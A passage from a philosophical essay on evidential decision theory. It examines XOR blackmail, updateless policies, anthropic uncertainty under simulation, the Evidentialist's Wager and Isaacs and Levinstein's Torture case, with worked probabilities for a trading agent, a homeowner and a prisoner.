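Before the message arrives, the trading agent's disposition to pay or refuse is no evidence about the scandal, so EDT has no grounds to favour either disposition as good news. A defender of EDT can therefore try to move the decision to that earlier time.

### A policy chosen before the message

Updateless choice keeps to the policy that looked best before the observation. Updateless EDT finds that policy by applying EDT's rule to policies instead of acts and leaving out the observation:

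Updateless EDT: the policy π that maximises E(V | POLICY = π)

The agent still conditions on its choice of policy, but the probability of a scandal is 0.4% either way, so a policy of refusing costs $99.6 million less in expectation than a policy of paying. Refusing is better for any prior probability p below 1, because with a demand of C it saves an expected (1 − p) × C. When the message arrives, the agent keeps to its policy and refuses, although it now expects to lose $150 million.

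For some time, Abram Demski thought XOR blackmail was the main effective argument for CDT over EDT. He changed his mind because updateless EDT refuses to pay, and because he thought an agent should be updateless whichever theory it starts from. A CDT agent can also gain from being updateless. In counterfactual blackmail, it pays once the virus is out, though before the researcher looked at its code it would have been willing to commit to refusing.

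Demski looked for a case that updateless EDT gets wrong. In a population of robots, half value smoking at +10 and half at −1, and all value being destroyed at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. The part of each robot that forms beliefs has no access to the robot's utility function, so a robot can learn what it likes only from what it does. Smoking would then be evidence that the robot will be destroyed, so smoke-lovers that follow EDT almost never smoke, even though abstaining doesn't save them. Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help, because the robots have no useful earlier state of ignorance to choose from. Demski admitted that hiding the utility function in this way is bad agent design, so the example is weaker than XOR blackmail would have been.

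An ordinary EDT agent with time to prepare can also avoid paying the researcher, by buying either the spam filter that Demski imagined or an equally valuable binding promise to refuse. Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a similar purchase in a version of Newcomb's problem where the experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays $1. An EDT agent that knew the contents would take both boxes whatever they were, and the predictor would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. So the agent pays the dollar to stay ignorant, takes one box and probably gets the million. They find this less troubling than paying merely to avoid bad news, since paying the dollar prevents a later choice that the agent already regards as a mistake. The same defence applies to buying the spam filter.

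As *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* points out, an EDT agent needs a full understanding of the situation and a chance to commit itself before it learns the crucial fact. But the trading agent has neither if it first hears of the scheme from the message. It would have needed a general commitment covering schemes that nobody had yet described to it. Demski's version of updatelessness provides such a commitment by having the agent choose its policy as soon as it comes into existence.

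But this replaces EDT's rule instead of defending it. An agent that conditions on the message still ranks paying above refusing. Some supporters of EDT don't want the replacement. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), accepts that an agent should commit to a good policy when it can. If it never did, he sees no reason for it to decide as though it were still ignorant, because the alternatives it once had to consider are no longer possible. DiGiovanni was writing about bets on coin tosses, but his view seems to imply that an uncommitted agent should pay when it gets the researcher's message. Demski's argument removes a reason for building agents on CDT rather than EDT, but it doesn't answer Soares and Fallenstein's complaint about the original rule.

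### If the message reaches a simulation

In *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, a post on Caspar Oesterheld's website, Johannes Treutlein (2017) considers a predictor who simulates the agent to find out what it would do. The simulation is useful only if the simulated agent cannot tell that it is simulated, so anyone reading the message should be unsure whether they are the real agent or the simulated one. Treutlein argues that this self-locating uncertainty makes the reasoning of decision theories "more updateless", because the agent reasons without knowing its position in the thought experiment.

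To check the effect on EDT in the trading case, suppose that the researcher runs one simulation whether or not there is a scandal, that the simulated and real agents choose alike, and that both care only about the real agent's money. An instance of the agent then reads the message in every case, even when the real agent receives no message. Refusing no longer proves that there is a scandal, because an agent who refuses also reads the message in simulation when there is no scandal.

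The exact probabilities depend on how the agent treats evidence about its own position. It could rule out only the possibilities in which nobody reads the message. Someone reads it in every possibility here, so the scandal keeps its prior probability of 0.4%. Or the agent could also weight each possibility by the number of instances that read the message, a rule called the self-indication assumption. The table applies both methods to the trading agent and to the homeowner with the termite letter, again using 0.4% as the prior probability of termites.

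| Agent and weighting | Chance of disaster if it pays | Chance if it refuses | Expected loss if it pays | Expected loss if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agent, prior weights | 0.4% | 0.4% | $100.2 million | $0.6 million |
| Trading agent, weighted by instances | 0.2% | 0.8% | $100.1 million | $1.2 million |
| Homeowner, prior weights | 0.4% | 0.4% | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Homeowner, weighted by instances | 0.2% | 0.8% | $3,000 | $8,000 |

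The trading agent refuses under either method. The homeowner refuses only if she keeps the prior weights. If she weights by instances, paying is still good news, because a refuser with termites reads the letter twice, once in simulation and once in reality, while a refuser without termites reads it only in simulation. Among payers, those without termites read it twice and those with termites read it only in simulation. Paying therefore lowers her estimate of the risk by about 0.6 percentage points, which is worth $6,000 to her and costs $1,000.

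So a simulation rescues EDT from the original case but not necessarily from its better-known restatement. A defender could insist on the prior weights, but needs a reason other than the answer those weights give. DiGiovanni calls it "bizarrely ad hoc" to adjust one's beliefs about the world to suit one's decision theory. The issue also arises for CDT. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) looks for self-locating beliefs that would make CDT choose the policy that was best in advance.

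The result also depends on the assumption about whose money matters. An agent might care only about the instance making the choice, have no money to lose if it is a simulation, and dread being one. On prior weights, such an agent is 99.8% likely to be a simulation if it reads the message and refuses, but only about 50% likely if it reads the message and pays. If being a simulation were as bad for the agent as losing more than about $100 million, EDT would recommend paying, this time for better news about whether the agent is real.

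The researcher might not simulate anyone, and might instead use the source code to prove what the agent will do, or recognise a kind of program whose behaviour is already familiar. Then only the real agent ever reads the message, and the original comparison of $100 million with $150 million still applies. But the trading agent would refuse to pay if it thought there was even just over a 0.2% chance that the researcher had used a simulation, because scandals are so rare that a refuser reading the message could easily be a simulation in a world without a scandal. On prior weights, the homeowner would have to be about 88% sure that the researcher had used a simulation before refusing.

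### Whether paying is a mistake

Oesterheld and Treutlein also co-wrote a broader argument for acting on EDT, *The Evidentialist's Wager*, with MacAskill, Vallinder and others. They consider an altruist who is unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct. They argue that she should hedge, and that when the theories conflict she should follow EDT even if she thinks CDT considerably more likely, because much more is at stake if EDT is right.

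A writer using the name Heighn used XOR blackmail to argue against the wager. Heighn argued that if EDT clearly gives the wrong answer to even one problem, it deserves no credence, which leaves nothing to hedge. A commenter thought no decision theory would meet this standard. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives some support to this view with a recipe for constructing a problem case against any decision theory. Skalse also considers the reply that two agents who seem to face the same problem may not face equivalent ones. This reply would block the recipe, but it would also affect how we compare theories in Newcomb's problem.

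Heighn accepted that the standard should cover only fair problems, roughly those where the outcome depends on what agents do or would do and not on the theory they use to decide. XOR blackmail is fair in this sense because the predictor would treat a CDT agent who paid exactly like an EDT agent who paid.

The commenter also questioned what "wrong answer" meant, quoting Oesterheld's view that there is no agreed measure for ranking decision theories, even on a single problem. Oesterheld suspected that settling on a measure would be about as hard as settling on a decision theory. In the blackmail case, for example, refusers do better among all agents, but payers do better among those who received the message, so the choice of comparison largely determines the choice of theory. Heighn replied that XOR blackmail was a good example because the right answer was so obvious, and conceded that this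 was an intuition, but said that parts of the case for the wager rested on intuitions too.

That seems a fair reply, though a limited one. Oesterheld's point means that nobody can refute EDT by appealing to a neutral measure of performance, but it doesn't make paying any more plausible. Heighn goes further and concludes from one bad verdict that EDT deserves no credence at all. That is much harder to accept, since someone could be confident that the homeowner should refuse and still be unsure whether to give up the intuition or the theory.

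The philosopher Arif Ahmed is more willing to give up the intuition. In *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), he sums up the theory as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." He acknowledges that it recommends some options that signal good news without causing it, and others that "scramble their own signals of bad news", but he finds both defensible. In his view, our decisions are as subject to outside influence as our digestion is, and only EDT fully accommodates this.

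Ahmed also disputes Lewis's charge that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein report that he distinguishes several senses of "ostrich-like". In some senses every standard decision theory is ostrich-like, and in others not even EDT is. He prefers to reserve the term for a theory on which you should manipulate your beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes you think everything is fantastic.

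EDT wouldn't recommend such a pill for its good news. If the trading agent could take a pill that convinced it there was no scandal, its present estimate of the risk, conditional on taking the pill, would still be 0.4%. But its estimate conditional on paying the researcher is zero, and with a perfect predictor that estimate is correct. We can infer from Ahmed's definition that the payment would not be ostrich-like, but this defends EDT only against the charge of self-deception. The agent believes the truth and still pays $100 million for something it knows the payment doesn't cause.

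### A case without an outside predictor

Isaacs and Levinstein don't want to argue about the word "ostrich". Instead of XOR blackmail, they prefer a case they call Torture, which requires only a prisoner who can predict his own behaviour.

Captors hold a man called John and toss a fair coin out of his sight. If it lands heads, they will eventually release him unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he learns the result, they show him a coloured light in each of two rounds. After tails, the light is red with probability 0.9 and green with probability 0.1. After heads, the probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light certain to be red. Paying in the second round achieves nothing, because no light follows it. His captors erase his memory after the first round, so he never knows which round he is in. John now sees a red light,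 and he is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red.

If John doesn't pay, he puts the probability of torture at 0.9. If he pays, he knows that the two lights are either both red or green followed by red. When both are red, the second is no evidence because he rigged it, and the probability of torture is 0.9. When the first was green, the green and red cancel and the probability is 0.5. He can't rule out being in the second round after a green light, so his overall estimate given payment is between 0.5 and 0.9. Torture therefore looks less likely if he pays, and if he cares enough about torture and little enough about a dollar, EDT recommends paying.

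It is easier to see what he has bought by imagining 200 Johns who pay and 200 who don't, with the coin landing tails for half of each group. On average:

| | Johns tortured | Red lights seen by those facing torture | Red lights seen in all | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | 100 | 189 | 218 | 86.7% |
| Non-payers | 100 | 180 | 200 | 90% |

The payers suffer just as much torture as the non-payers. They have arranged to see more red lights, so each one is slightly less alarming. In Newcomb's problem, supporters of EDT ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. Here the same question counts against EDT, because its followers spend a dollar or two and get nothing for it.

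Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-warning service to add false alarms, so that each warning is less worrying. EDT wouldn't recommend buying the false alarms in advance, since the risk of a migraine would be the same either way. But once a warning has come, learning that you had bought them would be good news. Similarly, John pays now because paying is evidence that he paid before.

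They also argue that the tickle defence does not apply to Torture, because the evidence comes from John's actual choice and not from any desire he might notice beforehand. They are right about desires, but if John already knew that he was a payer, paying would tell him nothing new, just as the homeowner would learn nothing from her payment if she knew her own predisposition.

Isaacs and Levinstein examine another weak point in the argument at length. Some philosophers accept the Relevance Limiting Thesis, the view that evidence about where you are in the world should not affect your beliefs about what the world is like, except by ruling out worlds in which nobody has your evidence. If they are right, the simulated homeowner should also keep her prior weights, and John learns only that he sees red at least once. The probability of that is 0.59 whether or not he pays, and the probability of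 tails and at least one red light is 0.495 either way. His estimated probability of torture is therefore about 0.84 in both cases, so he keeps his dollar.

Most specialists reject the thesis, but Isaacs and Levinstein also offer a version that doesn't depend on it. A second coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. No two lights look alike, so the thesis makes no difference. When John sees a dim red light, the probability of torture is about 0.867 if he is someone who pays at red lights and exactly 0.9 if he isn't. Isaacs and Levinstein say all the major views of self-locating belief yield these figures.

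The new version depends more on John's certainty that he treats all red lights alike. Paying at a dim light can affect only a later, bright one. The dim light is less alarming because he may have paid at an earlier bright light and so rigged the device. His payment now is good news only as a sign of what he does when he sees a slightly different light.

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, uses a similar premise to construct a set of bets that EDT agents accept although they are sure to lose overall. He builds on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. His argument works only if an agent's act is evidence of what she would do on other occasions when her information is different but "symmetric". If it is, she accepts the losing bets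 whichever of the two main views she takes of the probabilities on waking.

An evidentialist who treated dim and bright red lights as separate decisions could refuse to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein say, without showing the calculation, that John would rather pay at every red light than at only one brightness. But when the light in front of him is dim, a policy of paying only at bright ones gives the same 0.867 and saves him the dollar.
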